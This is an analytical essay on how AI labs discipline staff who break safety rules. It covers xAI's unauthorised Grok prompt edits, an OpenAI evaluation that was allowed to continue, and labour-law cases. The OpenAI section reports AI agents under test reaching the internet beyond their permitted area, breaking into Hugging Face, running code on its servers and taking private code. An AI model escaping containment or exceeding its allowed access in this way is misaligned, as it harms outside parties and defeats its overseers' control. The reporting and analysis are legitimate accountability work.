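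Cherny argued that the answer to an incident like this was to find ways to go faster rather than add process. He is probably right about slips, because a hurried engineer can skip another sign-off, while a script that blocks source files works equally well when everyone is tired. The check by Claude is less certain to help, because engineers who trust it may stop looking for themselves.

### xAI and the changes to Grok's instructions

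Grok follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions it reads before answering a user. Editing the prompt can change Grok's answers to everyone at once, without retraining the model.

In February 2025, users of X found that somebody had instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and chief engineer, said the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk, who owned xAI, was not involved. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his explanation that an employee had thought the change would help and had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

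Babuschkin was kinder in another post, which eWeek quotes: "We love everyone on the team, and people make mistakes." He also admitted that code reviewers had missed the change, so the failure was not the employee's alone.

Mentioning OpenAI did not explain the lapse, and it drew attention away from xAI's reviewers and towards a rival company. It may also have let colleagues identify the employee, and a public hint like that may hurt a person more than a written warning on file. Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should", since xAI lets users see its prompts and users had caught the problem. But a company that relies on users to find a bad instruction already in use is not reviewing its prompts well.

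Three months later somebody changed Grok's prompt again. From about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball, HBO or a photo of a dog. xAI said late the following day that an "unauthorized modification" had violated its policies and values. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company said someone had "circumvented" its code review for prompt changes.

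An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) attributed the change to an employee, and xAI's promise to stop employees from editing the prompt without review suggests the same. But Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reported that the company had avoided saying so outright. The public therefore does not know how senior the person was. An engineer who acted alone would deserve a different response from one who carried out an order. If there was an order, the investigation should move to whoever gave it.

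xAI announced several changes this time. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on each edit, add checks so that no employee could change the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out, it did not disclose what had happened to the staff involved. There are good reasons to keep a sanction private. Even so, xAI could have said that it had dealt with the matter under its disciplinary rules without identifying anyone, and other staff would have learned that the company took the circumvention of a review seriously. It may have told them internally.

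The new checks covered only one of the ways staff can alter Grok's behaviour. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI blamed an update to other code made the night before, and said it had removed that code and rebuilt the system, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Nothing suggests that anyone broke a rule in July, so the episode does not show that the check on prompt edits failed. But xAI did fall short of the transparency it had promised. The developer Simon Willison found that one of the instructions xAI blamed for the July replies had never appeared in its published prompts, and he criticised the company for updating them by hand. The public therefore could not have caught that instruction as it had caught the one in February.

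The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Engineers can also change a model's answers through further training, which a rule about prompts does not cover.

xAI's forgiving tone in February would look worse if Devin Kim won his lawsuit. His repeated warnings covered the risk that Grok could spread discrimination, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* (2026). If he is right about why xAI dismissed him, the company forgave an employee whose unapproved edit had protected its owner from criticism and fired one who had criticised its product. No court has yet tested his claims.

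### OpenAI's decision to let a test continue

OpenAI's lapse, if it was one, was a judgement made under uncertainty. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on 27 June 2026 a security tool alerted the company to suspicious activity. On-call staff traced the activity to AI agents undergoing an evaluation and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

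Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. In its technical report in late August, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but only "with the benefit of hindsight". By then it had paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of Astra. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI would also make more lasting changes by restricting network access during tests, isolating risky projects, monitoring its models more closely and alerting staff to problems within 30 minutes.

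OpenAI's postmortem revealed very little about what the on-call staff had been thinking. In a review titled *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that it contained essentially no reasoning by any employee. Without that reasoning, nobody outside the company can apply the substitution test properly.

The most important missing fact is whether the staff on duty knew about an earlier incident. In late May, another team at OpenAI had seen agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Staff who knew about this in June had strong grounds to stop the test. Without that knowledge, they would have seen only a single odd alert, and a comparable colleague might well have let the test run. In that case, the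 failure lies in how OpenAI passed warnings from one team to another.

The staff also needed the authority to stop an evaluation and guidance on when to do so. OpenAI has not identified a written rule that they broke. If no such rule existed, they did not commit a breach, and the company was right to remind readers about hindsight.

Pressure from executives may also have affected the decision. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report from 29 September. According to that report, two employees emailed top executives months before the attack because they worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the two employees said no extra security measures followed.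 It is not known whether the on-call staff had heard of this exchange, but if they understood the release date to be the priority, stopping a test would have meant defying their leaders on the basis of one alert.

Security practitioners put most of the blame on the organisation. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes IANS adviser Jessica Hebenstreit, who welcomed OpenAI's report but thought it exposed "many failures and lack of controls that could have prevented this". The evidence fits an organisational failure better than carelessness on one shift.

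Faster alerts probably would not have changed what happened on 27 June. The tool raised the alarm and staff investigated it, but the problem was what they decided next. A standing order to stop any test in which agents leave their permitted area, unless a named senior person approves continuing, would have taken that decision away from whoever was on call. Stricter isolation should also help, because it limits the damage when somebody misjudges an alert.

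OpenAI had legal reasons to say little about individuals. By the time the report came out, fifteen US states had told it to preserve documents and Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it, so a frank record of each engineer's thinking might have ended up in court. Its restraint still contrasts with its dismissal of three safety researchers a few weeks later, although OpenAI accused those three of violating clear policies and has not accused the on-call staff of doing so.

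### Cherny's claim and the Grok case

Cherny's view that an individual is never at fault fits the Claude Code leak, at least on Anthropic's account, and may also fit the June alert. The Grok change of May 2025 is harder to reconcile with that view because someone bypassed a review meant to stop that kind of edit.

A defender of Cherny could rightly reply that xAI's process was still to blame, since it allowed one person to change the live prompt in the middle of the night. xAI more or less admitted this by promising stronger checks. But the same argument applies to any misconduct. A better lock would have stopped a burglar, but the burglar is still at fault. If every act counts as a failure of process because a better process would have prevented it, the claim doesn't help a manager decide what to do about a particular person.

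Reason's decision tree does help here, because it includes whether the procedure was workable, which the word "circumvented" leaves open. Suppose that xAI's review was quick and well known, and that the employee evaded it by using a colleague's account. In that case the process was weak, but the employee was also at fault, and probably reckless. Now suppose that the employee used an emergency route that the whole team used whenever no reviewer was awake. Most colleagues would have done the same, so it would be better to coach the employee and close the route.

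The February episode makes the May one harder to excuse. By May, xAI's engineers could hardly have missed that a single unapproved edit could embarrass the company around the world, so an employee could not easily claim to have overlooked the risk. But they had also seen their chief engineer forgive the first edit and declare that the system was working. Marx warned that staff test whether managers mean what they say about a rule. Two incidents are too few to show that leniency caused the second, and different people may have been responsible. Still, the usual argument for forgiving a person is that the organisation can then concentrate on fixing the process, and xAI announced no new check on prompt edits in February, so it gained little from forgiving the employee.

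Another problem with blaming the process is that managers design it. Somebody at Anthropic decided how much of the release to automate, and executives at OpenAI reportedly put the schedule ahead of closer monitoring. A manager who says the process failed may be describing their own decision in a way that leaves nobody accountable for it.

Cherny was speaking to a team about what looks like an honest mistake, and he may not have had deliberate evasion in mind. His remark is good advice to look at the system first, but as a disciplinary policy it would amount to the blanket amnesty that Reason rejected.

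### The labs' published policies

Anthropic's formal policy is more cautious than Cherny's remark. It covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of voluntary rules for testing and safeguarding models as they become more capable. Anthropic issued a new version of its RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy to staff in February 2026 and published it on 24 March, a week before the Claude Code leak (Anthropic, 2026). The new version expanded the reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might violate the RSP. This is valuable because a researcher who is unsure of a rule can ask about it before acting.

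Anthropic staff have three main channels for raising safety concerns, according to the company's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026): an emergency alert system for when someone may be misusing its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the RSP. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, adds that the anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and that research partners and evaluation organisations also seem to be able to use the channel.

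At Anthropic, anonymous reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the RSP. The officer understands the rules but may also have made the decision being reported, so reports about the officer go to the board. Anthropic promises to investigate reports, take "proportional corrective action" when it substantiates one, and keep the board informed of serious cases and general trends. It forbids retaliation against people who report and can discipline employees who retaliate.

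"Proportional corrective action" could mean action proportional to the harm done, the risk the person took or the person's intention, and these can call for different responses. An engineer who accidentally exposes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has done enormous harm without meaning to, while one who deliberately disables a safeguard for an hour may have done none. On a just-culture approach the second engineer deserves the sterner response, but a manager who takes "proportional" to mean proportional to harm would respond more sternly to the first and could still claim to be following the policy.

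AIWI also notes that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the RSP, while other misconduct and violations of law come under policies that Anthropic had not published. The Claude Code leak probably fell outside the policy because it exposed a product's code and no model weights. Many small breaches may also fall outside it, such as lending a colleague a login to a system that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

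The most serious omission in Anthropic's published policy is that it does not explain how the company treats employees who report their own breaches. Protection from retaliation means that managers may not punish an employee for making a report, but it need not stop them from punishing the breach it reveals. Anonymity offers little protection to someone whose name is in the access log. A researcher who discovers that she skipped a required check therefore has to guess whether reporting it will count in her favour, which Anthropic could clarify by adding one sentence to the policy.

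In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days past the three-month deadline in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The second lapse matters more because a weak test can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every instance and did not publicly blame anyone. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months, reasoning that rushing makes tests worse, and began tracking the gaps in its methods.

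Employees might reasonably take this as a sign that they can admit a late evaluation without disaster, although a company that is lenient with itself may still be harsher with an individual. Relaxing a rule soon after breaking it also carries some risk. The change was probably justified here, because a deadline shouldn't make the work worse. But if Anthropic made a habit of it, the company could drift in the way Vaughan described at NASA.

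OpenAI makes a very similar promise in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the counterpart of Anthropic's RSP. It says it will investigate possible noncompliance and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if it confirms a report. Staff can report through its Raising Concerns Policy, which OpenAI published in October 2024 after an outcry over exit agreements that restricted former employees from criticising the company. This policy is not limited to a single safety framework, as Anthropic's is. However, the promise of proportional action applies only to breaches of the Preparedness Framework, and a dispute over confidential documents may not count as one. The three safety researchers dismissed in October 2026 might therefore be unable to hold OpenAI to it.

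Google DeepMind publishes less that is specific to AI safety staff. Version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, covers the dangers of models and how to contain them, but has no procedure for dealing with an employee who breaks it. The company's staff come under Google's general Code of Conduct, which prohibits retaliation against people who report possible violations and allows discipline, including dismissal, for failing to follow the code. This rule is so broad that it leaves nearly everything to the manager, and a researcher could lose her job for lending a colleague a login or for selling a model's weights.

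## Court and arbitration rulings on workers who broke safety rules

Judges and labour arbitrators have spent decades deciding whether employers went too far in dismissing people who broke safety rules. The rulings below involve factory, sewer, propane and coal workers, and mostly come from workplaces where the employer had to justify the dismissal. They are useful to an AI lab because both sides had to produce evidence and a neutral decision-maker had to explain the ruling.

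### An unlocked machine in Ontario

John Plester had worked for PolyOne Canada, a maker of plastic pellets, for 17 years, the last six as a supervisor. The company's "Cardinal Rules" on safety required staff to lock out a machine (secure it so that it could not start) before working on it. According to *Isolated Safety Violation* (2013), they also required staff to report violations immediately.

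One evening Plester started work on a machine without locking it out. His subordinates noticed and locked it out themselves. He knew he had to tell the health and safety coordinator, but he went home without doing so, and his subordinates reported him before his next shift. PolyOne investigated and dismissed him for cause, without notice or pay in place of notice. The company argued that he had destroyed the trust his job required.

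An Ontario court ruled for Plester in 2011 and awarded him 14 months' salary. HR Reporter's *Termination for serious safety violation inconsistent with past discipline* gives two of the judge's reasons. PolyOne had previously suspended employees for a week when they failed to lock out a machine, so dismissing Plester was inconsistent with its own practice. Plester also had not planned to break the rules, and the judge attributed his delay in reporting to "at most a 'deer in the headlights' freezing of intellect".

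Ontario's appeal court upheld the decision in 2013, although Mondaq's *Plester v PolyOne Canada Inc update* notes that the court disagreed with part of the trial judge's reasoning. According to the law firm Hicks Morley's *Court of Appeal Upholds Finding that One Health and Safety Violation* (2013), the appeal judges found dismissal disproportionate because Plester had long service and very little discipline on his file, had not put other employees at risk, and was planning to report the violation, though late. The judges did not accept that he had destroyed the company's trust.

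The finding about the late report is the most generous part of the ruling. Plester had also allegedly tried to talk his subordinates out of reporting him, and a supervisor who succeeds at that does more damage than one who leaves a single machine unlocked. But leniency towards late reports has a practical purpose, because if an employer treats lateness itself as grounds for dismissal, anyone who has missed the deadline by even an hour has nothing to gain by coming forward.

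An Ontario employer can normally dismiss someone without cause by giving reasonable notice or pay in place of it. Plester's dispute with PolyOne was therefore about whether the company owed him money, and he did not get his job back when he won.

Canadian courts judge such cases by a standard the Supreme Court of Canada set in *McKinley v. BC Tel* (2001). Martin McKinley, an accountant on medical leave for high blood pressure, lost his job at a telephone company, which later accused him of lying about the treatment available to him. The court held that dishonesty does not automatically justify dismissal. A judge or jury must consider the circumstances and seriousness of the misconduct and decide whether it caused the employment relationship to break down. The sanction must be proportionate to the misconduct, partly because work matters so much to a person's identity and livelihood. The Alberta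 Court of Queen's Bench (2018) treated the same principles as applying to misconduct other than dishonesty.

To win under *McKinley*, an employer that says it has lost trust in someone has to show that the person's conduct was bad enough to make the loss of trust reasonable.

### A sewer entry in London

Robert Newbound inspected and maintained sewer valves for Thames Water, where he had worked for 34 years. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Newbound v Thames Water Utilities Ltd* (2015) describes in unusual detail how he lost his job.

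On 19 July 2011, Newbound and a contractor, Alan King, were due to inspect a sewer in east London. Their manager read out a new safety form, which required full breathing apparatus, and both men signed it. Newbound later admitted that he had only skimmed it. Shaun Andrews was in charge of safety at the site, a role he had held since April. He checked the air three times, found it safe, and let the two men climb down about three metres wearing dust masks and carrying a gas monitor.

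Two senior managers were on the surface. One of them, Mike Gunn, saw the men come out without breathing apparatus, but the work stopped because a rescue winch, which was Andrews's responsibility, was missing. Andrews fetched one, the managers left, and the two men went down again for half an hour, still in dust masks. Nobody was hurt. Gunn did not discover until the next day that the paperwork required breathing apparatus.

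Thames Water dismissed Newbound for gross misconduct. Its managers reasoned that he had signed the form, had the training to know better, was the most senior worker on site, and had twice put himself and King in danger of death. They also thought he had avoided responsibility by pointing out that Andrews was in charge. Andrews received a 12-month written warning, an improvement plan and a retraining course. Thames Water told King's employer that it no longer wanted him in its trunk sewers.

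Under English law, a judge must decide whether dismissal fell within the band of reasonable responses open to an employer, not whether he or she would have dismissed the employee. The employment judge who first heard the case found that no reasonable employer would have dismissed Newbound. An appeal tribunal overturned this in 2014 because it thought the judge had substituted his own opinion for the company's. The Court of Appeal restored his decision a year later, nearly four years after the dismissal.

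Lord Justice Bean relied on four findings. The form was fairly new, and nobody had trained Newbound in its significance. Newbound had long used his own judgement about breathing apparatus, and the company had accepted this because it trusted his experience. Bean inferred that managers must have known about the practice, since somebody always supervised these entries from the surface. If Thames Water wanted to end the practice, managers first had to make clear that a worker could now lose his job for going without breathing apparatus.

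The company argued that courts should give employers far more freedom in health and safety cases, but Bean replied that no special rule applied to them. The company also argued that Newbound's long service counted against him, because a man with his experience should have known better, and that his 34 years with a clean record were irrelevant to such a serious breach. Bean thought this would stretch the band of reasonable responses "to an infinite width".

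Thames Water had a point that experience makes a worker's ignorance of a danger less believable, but it gave no weight to the other side's valid point that a long clean record is good evidence that a warning would be enough.

The unequal treatment was a separate ground for the ruling, and Bean wrote that he had "rarely seen such an obvious case of unjustified disparity". Andrews had been in charge and had approved both entries, yet the company charged him with ordinary misconduct, for which he could not be dismissed. Managers cited his inexperience and remorse. English courts let an employer be more lenient with someone who admits fault, but Newbound had admitted going in without the apparatus when managers first asked him. Thames Water had interviewed Andrews, but not Newbound, during its disciplinary investigation.

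The employment judge held Newbound 40 per cent responsible for his own dismissal, which reduced his award, and ordered the company to pay about £54,000. This is a sensible way to treat a real breach that did not warrant dismissal.

### A propane leak in Saskatchewan

Leonard Balzer delivered propane for Federated Co-operatives, which had hired him in 1996 and trained him at length. Rudner's *No excuses* reports that in the autumn of 2002, Balzer left his truck unattended several times while it was filling and did not secure its rear wheels. He then reversed with the hoses still attached and tore a valve loose, and vapour escaped for 15 to 30 minutes.

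Balzer's next actions made things much worse. He went to a neighbouring property to borrow a wrench while the vapour was still escaping. Afterwards he phoned a colleague about 100 kilometres away and went to lunch for an hour. He had tried his supervisor by radio but left no message, and he never called the 24-hour emergency number on the card in his wallet. When the colleague arrived, he had to persuade Balzer to tell a senior manager. Because he had a meeting the next day, Balzer then left the colleague to deal with the problem.

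In *Balzer v. Federated Co-operatives Ltd. et al* (2014), the Saskatchewan Court of Queen's Bench upheld Balzer's dismissal after checking seven conditions for dismissing someone over a broken rule. The employer must have distributed the rule, made sure employees knew it, enforced it consistently and warned that breaking it could lead to dismissal. The rule must be reasonable and the breach serious enough, and the employee must have no reasonable excuse. Balzer said propane vapour had clouded his judgement, but the court found no objective evidence of any symptoms. It also accepted that the company could no longer trust him in an emergency.

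Balzer argued on appeal that faulty equipment had caused the leak and that the danger was smaller than the company claimed, but the Saskatchewan Court of Appeal upheld his dismissal in *Balzer v. Federated Co-operatives Limited* (2018). Rudner quotes the court's response to the equipment argument, which was that the company had dismissed him for ignoring its procedures before, during and after the leak, not for the leak itself. A just culture would frame the case the same way, because Balzer chose to go to lunch, even if reversing with the hoses attached may have been a lapse.

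Plester and Balzer both broke a major rule at a company that took safety seriously, and both were slow to report it. Balzer's delay exposed other people to an uncontrolled hazard, while Plester's subordinates had already made the machine safe. Federated had also met the requirement to enforce its rules consistently, which PolyOne could not meet because it had given other employees a week's suspension.

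Arbitrators have reached different decisions on whether a safety breach justifies dismissal. One in Alberta let a company dismiss a lead mechanic with seven years' service for a lockout violation, mainly because the company had made exceptional efforts to keep its plant safe, according to Mondaq's *Policy violation was just cause for dismissal*. OHS Insider's *Arbitrator Imposes One Month Suspension for Lockout Infraction* describes an electrician in Ontario who also failed to lock out the system he was working on. He already had two infractions, but the arbitrator reduced his dismissal to a month's unpaid suspension because his record over 23 years was otherwise clean. HR Reporter's *Service technician's misconduct creates serious public safety risk in Saskatchewan* describes an arbitrator who upheld the dismissal of a technician with four decades of discipline-free service because he had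 created a serious hazard for the public.

No formula fits all of these rulings. Long service helps workers but does not guarantee a ruling in their favor. Employers seem to do best when they had trained the worker and enforced the rule, and when the breach endangered other people, although half a dozen cases are too few to prove a pattern.

### The seven questions of just cause

Nearly every union contract in the United States says that an employer needs just cause to discipline someone, and few define it. In 1966 the arbitrator Carroll Daugherty attached a list of seven questions to his decision in a dispute at the Enterprise Wire Company. As set out by Daugherty (1966), in *Test Applicable For Learning Whether Employer Had Just And Proper Cause*, they ask in substance:

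1. Did the company warn the employee of the likely disciplinary consequences of the conduct?
2. Was the rule reasonably related to the orderly, efficient and safe running of the business, and to what the company could properly expect of the employee?
3. Before imposing discipline, did the company try to find out whether the employee had really broken the rule?
4. Was the investigation fair and objective?
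5. Did it produce substantial evidence that the employee was guilty?
6. Has the company applied its rules and penalties evenhandedly to all employees?
7. Was the penalty reasonably related to the seriousness of the proven offence and to the employee's record?

A single "no" normally means that the employer lacked just cause. If one "no" is weak and several other answers strongly favour the company, the arbitrator may reduce the penalty, for example by reinstating the employee without back pay.

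Daugherty's notes are stricter than the questions. Under the third question, employees have a right to know the charge "with reasonable precision" and to defend themselves, and a hearing after the dismissal normally comes too late because positions have hardened by then. Under the fourth, a manager may act as both prosecutor and judge but may not also be a witness. Under the sixth, a company that has been lax about a rule may start enforcing it strictly only after telling everyone, a requirement Thames Water would have failed.

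Many arbitrators dislike the list of just-cause questions. Labor Notes' *Time to Update the Union Handbook on 'Just Cause'* cites a 2008 study in which only 8.5 per cent of arbitrators used it. Dunsford, in *Arbitral discretion*, called it misleading because it came from the railroad industry, whereas arbitrators elsewhere hear the evidence afresh. Montana Department of Labor & Industry's *Just Cause* describes the questions as "once the gold standard" and stresses how much discretion arbitrators have. A manager can still use the questions as a checklist before deciding on a penalty.

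Labor Notes also objects that nothing in Daugherty's list or notes requires progressive discipline. The seventh question partly addresses this, since his notes rule out harsh discipline for a trivial offence unless the employee has committed several before. But an employer could pass all seven questions without considering a lighter penalty.

### The Douglas factors

The test for US federal employees does include lighter penalties. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears their appeals, set out twelve factors in *Douglas v. Veterans Administration* (1981). OPM's *The Douglas Factors*, from the government's personnel office, tells supervisors to weigh them when choosing a penalty. In brief, they are:

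1. how serious the offence was, how it related to the job, and whether it was intentional, inadvertent, malicious, for gain or frequently repeated
2. the employee's level and type of job
3. past discipline
4. past work, including length of service and performance
5. the effect on the employee's ability to do the job and on supervisors' confidence
6. consistency with the penalties other employees received for similar offences
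7. consistency with the agency's table of penalties, if it has one
8. publicity and damage to the agency's reputation
9. how clearly the employee knew the rule or had received a warning about it
10. the potential for rehabilitation
11. mitigating circumstances, such as unusual tensions at work, mental impairment or provocation
12. whether a milder sanction would deter such conduct

The tenth and twelfth factors would have helped Newbound, who offered to retrain and asked for a second chance. The eighth is harder to defend because it lets a supervisor punish an employee more heavily if a newspaper reported the incident, which brings outcome bias back into the decision.

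The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Determining the Appropriate Penalty for Federal Employees Charged With Misconduct* (2026) ended the requirement to consider all twelve factors in every case. The board now asks whether the penalty is "within the tolerable limits of reasonableness" in all the circumstances. The change took effect on 5 October 2026, and either side may still raise any factor that matters to the case, according to FedManager's *MSPB Finalizes Rule Overhauling Federal Employee Discipline Appeals*. The personnel office had complained that managers were losing cases for failing to document each factor in enough detail. Raymond Limon, a former board member, replied that agencies won more than 80 per cent of the time, according to FedManager's *Trump Administration Proposes Major Overhaul of Federal Employee Discipline Rules*. He suggested that the factors may reveal the problem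 rather than cause it.

Limon is probably right that the list did more good than harm. Managers who have to explain in writing why a suspension would not be enough may realize that a suspension is sufficient. Some federal staff have lost the right to appeal as well as the list, because a separate OPM rule removes that right from people whose jobs the government moves into a new category for policy-influencing positions.

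### A second chance in a safety-sensitive job

James Smith drove heavy vehicles on public roads for Eastern Associated Coal, and federal rules required him to take random drug tests. When he tested positive for marijuana in 1996, the company tried to dismiss him. An arbitrator found no just cause for dismissal and instead ordered a 30-day unpaid suspension, treatment for substance abuse and further random tests. Smith passed four tests and failed another in 1997. The company tried again to dismiss him, and a second arbitrator also reinstated him, citing 17 years of good work and a family problem that had led to the lapse.

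The conditions were much tougher this time. Smith had to serve more than three months' suspension without pay, reimburse the company and the union for the costs of both arbitrations, and continue with treatment and testing. He also had to hand over a signed, undated letter of resignation, to take effect if he failed another test within five years.

In *Eastern Associated Coal Corp. v. Mine Workers* (2000), the US Supreme Court upheld an arbitration award reinstating Smith, a driver of heavy vehicles who had failed two drug tests. Eastern had argued that letting a drug user drive such vehicles was against public policy. The Court considered whether Smith's reinstatement, rather than his drug use, violated a clear and dominant public policy. It ruled that reinstatement did not, because federal law on testing drivers aimed at rehabilitation as well as deterrence and did not require employers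 to dismiss someone who had failed twice.

Judges give arbitrators great freedom because the company and the union have agreed to accept their decisions, so the ruling does not mean that the court thought the arbitrator had chosen wisely. But the case shows that employers can use progressive discipline in a job where mistakes can kill strangers, even after a second offence, if they can keep checking on the worker.

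### At-will employment and the Cotran rule

Most researchers at American AI labs work at will, so they could not use any of these tests to challenge a dismissal. The seven questions apply where a contract, usually a union contract, requires just cause. The Douglas factors apply to federal employees, and *McKinley* is Canadian law. A researcher in London has more protection because the law behind Newbound's claim covers most employees there after a qualifying period.

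California also presumes that employment is at will, but an employee can overcome the presumption by proving that the employer promised to dismiss only for good cause. The company's policies or its assurances to the employee, for example, can imply such a promise. The state's Supreme Court explained what the promise requires in *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall International* (1998).

An insurance broker fired Ralph Cotran, an executive, after two employees accused him of sexual harassment, which he denied. The trial judge told the jurors to decide whether he had harassed them, and they found for Cotran. The California Supreme Court sent the case back, ruling that a jury must decide whether the employer reached its conclusion honestly, after an appropriate investigation, and for reasons that were not arbitrary or a pretext. The employee must have had notice of the alleged misconduct and a chance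 to respond.

An employer can therefore win even if it got the facts wrong, as long as it investigated carefully. English law takes a similar approach. The rule is fair to managers, who cannot compel witnesses to testify, but it mainly addresses how they established the facts and gives little guidance on whether the penalty was too heavy. It also comes from a case about an implied promise, and the court left open whether an explicit promise might require a different standard.

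Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that they will take proportional action over breaches of their safety frameworks, but their staff may not be able to enforce those published policies as promises. A Louisiana jury found that a hotel employee was not at will because of a promise to dismiss only for cause and after a "fair and complete investigation", according to ALFA International's *Labor & Employment*. But technology companies usually have new staff sign a statement that employment is at will, and California courts rarely let an implied promise override a signed one. A lab that wants its staff to rely on the word "proportional" would have to put it in their contracts.

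### The seven questions and OpenAI's dismissals

A court probably would not require OpenAI to answer Daugherty's questions about the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026, but the questions help show what the public record lacks. In the table, "met" means the record supports answering yes, "unmet" means it supports answering no, and "unknown" means it does not settle the question.

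| Question | Mark | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning of consequences | Unknown | OpenAI says its policies were clear. The researchers say the rules for outside investigators were still changing. Neither side has produced a warning about penalties. |
| 2. Reasonable rule | Met | An AI company has good reason to protect sensitive information and executives' email. |
| 3. Inquiry and a chance to answer | Unmet | OpenAI says it investigated, but Korbak says nobody told him what he had said wrongly or when, and Balesni describes only a general complaint. |
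| 4. Fair investigation | Unknown | OpenAI has not said who investigated, who decided, or whether the person deciding was also a witness. |
| 5. Substantial evidence | Unknown | OpenAI has published none. Wang admits opening an executive's email but says it was an accident. |
| 6. Equal treatment | Unknown | Nobody has shown how OpenAI treated other staff who shared similar material. |
| 7. Proportionate penalty | Unknown | OpenAI alleges repeated violations but has not described them or said whether it gave any earlier warning. |

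The "unmet" rating relies on the researchers' own accounts. OpenAI could change it to "met" by showing that investigators put specific accusations to each researcher before deciding. The rating might also be "met" for Wang alone, because she knew which email was at issue.

On the first question, Daugherty excuses an employer from giving a warning when anyone would know the conduct was seriously wrong, as with theft. Selling a model's weights would qualify, but talking to METR would not, because OpenAI itself had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to the Associated Press. If Korbak went beyond what OpenAI had authorised, the company would have to show that somebody had told him what the limit was. Press coverage of its earlier dismissals over confidential documents would not be enough, since Daugherty wanted the company itself to tell employees about the rule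 and the penalty.

The sixth question may be the most important, and *Newbound* shows how to approach it. An employer can treat people unequally by punishing one of two employees more heavily for the same incident, or by punishing conduct that it used to accept. The three researchers make the second complaint when they say that OpenAI dismissed them for normal conduct. Newbound won on this point because his managers must have known how he worked. Balesni says that his managers knew about his outside work too, but they may have known that he was talking to other organisations without knowing which documents he sent them. Emails showing that a manager saw an edited document and didn't object would help him a great deal.

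The seventh question could have different answers for the three. Dismissal was far too harsh if Wang opened one message by accident and reported it within minutes, but it would be easy to defend if either of the others had kept sending restricted material after a warning.

In an arbitration, the employer has to prove its case, so OpenAI would lose if it left these five questions unanswered. But it could present its evidence in private.

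### When an employer may skip the steps

An AI company could object that progressive discipline was designed for factories, where a supervisor can see whether a machine is locked and a second warning to a forgetful worker usually still comes in time. A leaked secret cannot be recovered, and the lab may not discover a second breach until a competitor or a foreign government has used the information. An employee who resents a warning also still has access to everything needed to do more harm.

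The objection is a good one, and the rulings already allow for it. Daugherty wrote that "dismissal for a really serious first offense" is not in itself unreasonable, even after many years of unblemished work. Balzer lost his job over the events of one day. No test described here would require a lab to give only a written warning to someone who copied a model's weights for a competitor.

Labs may have a stronger case than most factories. Ontario's appeal judges counted it in Plester's favour that he had not put other employees at risk, while the propane driver and the Saskatchewan technician had created hazards for other people. A researcher who disables the safeguards on a dangerous model is closer to the propane driver than to Plester.

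But an employer can't skip the steps because the work is dangerous. PolyOne and Thames Water both argued, correctly, that a breach could have killed someone, and both lost. Each had to show that the particular employee's conduct was grave, given what he knew and what the company had tolerated before. A lab that has let researchers decide for themselves what to remove from a document would struggle to show that the next researcher to do so committed gross misconduct, however valuable the document was.

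Suspension is a simpler way than dismissal to address the worry about continued access. Daugherty advised employers who must act immediately to suspend the person while they investigate, and to reinstate them with full back pay if they turn out to be innocent. A lab can cut off a researcher's access within minutes and take two weeks to decide on the penalty.

What the lab should do next depends on whether it can check the person's future conduct. Smith could go back to driving because a drug test is cheap and fairly reliable. An engineer who turned off logging could return on similar terms, since the lab can easily see whether the logs are running. The lab has no comparable test for whether someone has photographed a screen or described a training method over dinner, so it has more reason to dismiss a person who deliberately leaked secrets, even the first time.

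## Crackdowns at Los Alamos and in the US missile force

In July 2004, the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, halted nearly all work there after two apparent breaches in a week. In 2014, the US Air Force found that dozens of officers at a nuclear missile base had cheated on tests or kept quiet about colleagues who did. Air Force leaders blamed a system that demanded perfection. Managers who want an AI lab to be as disciplined as a nuclear site can learn from how strictness worked out at these two.

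### Los Alamos before the shutdown

The University of California had run Los Alamos for the federal government since 1943. Officials in Washington pressed its director to step down after a series of security and accounting problems in 2002, according to *Nanos Leaves Los Alamos* (Dawson, 2005). G. Peter Nanos, a retired navy admiral, replaced him in January 2003.

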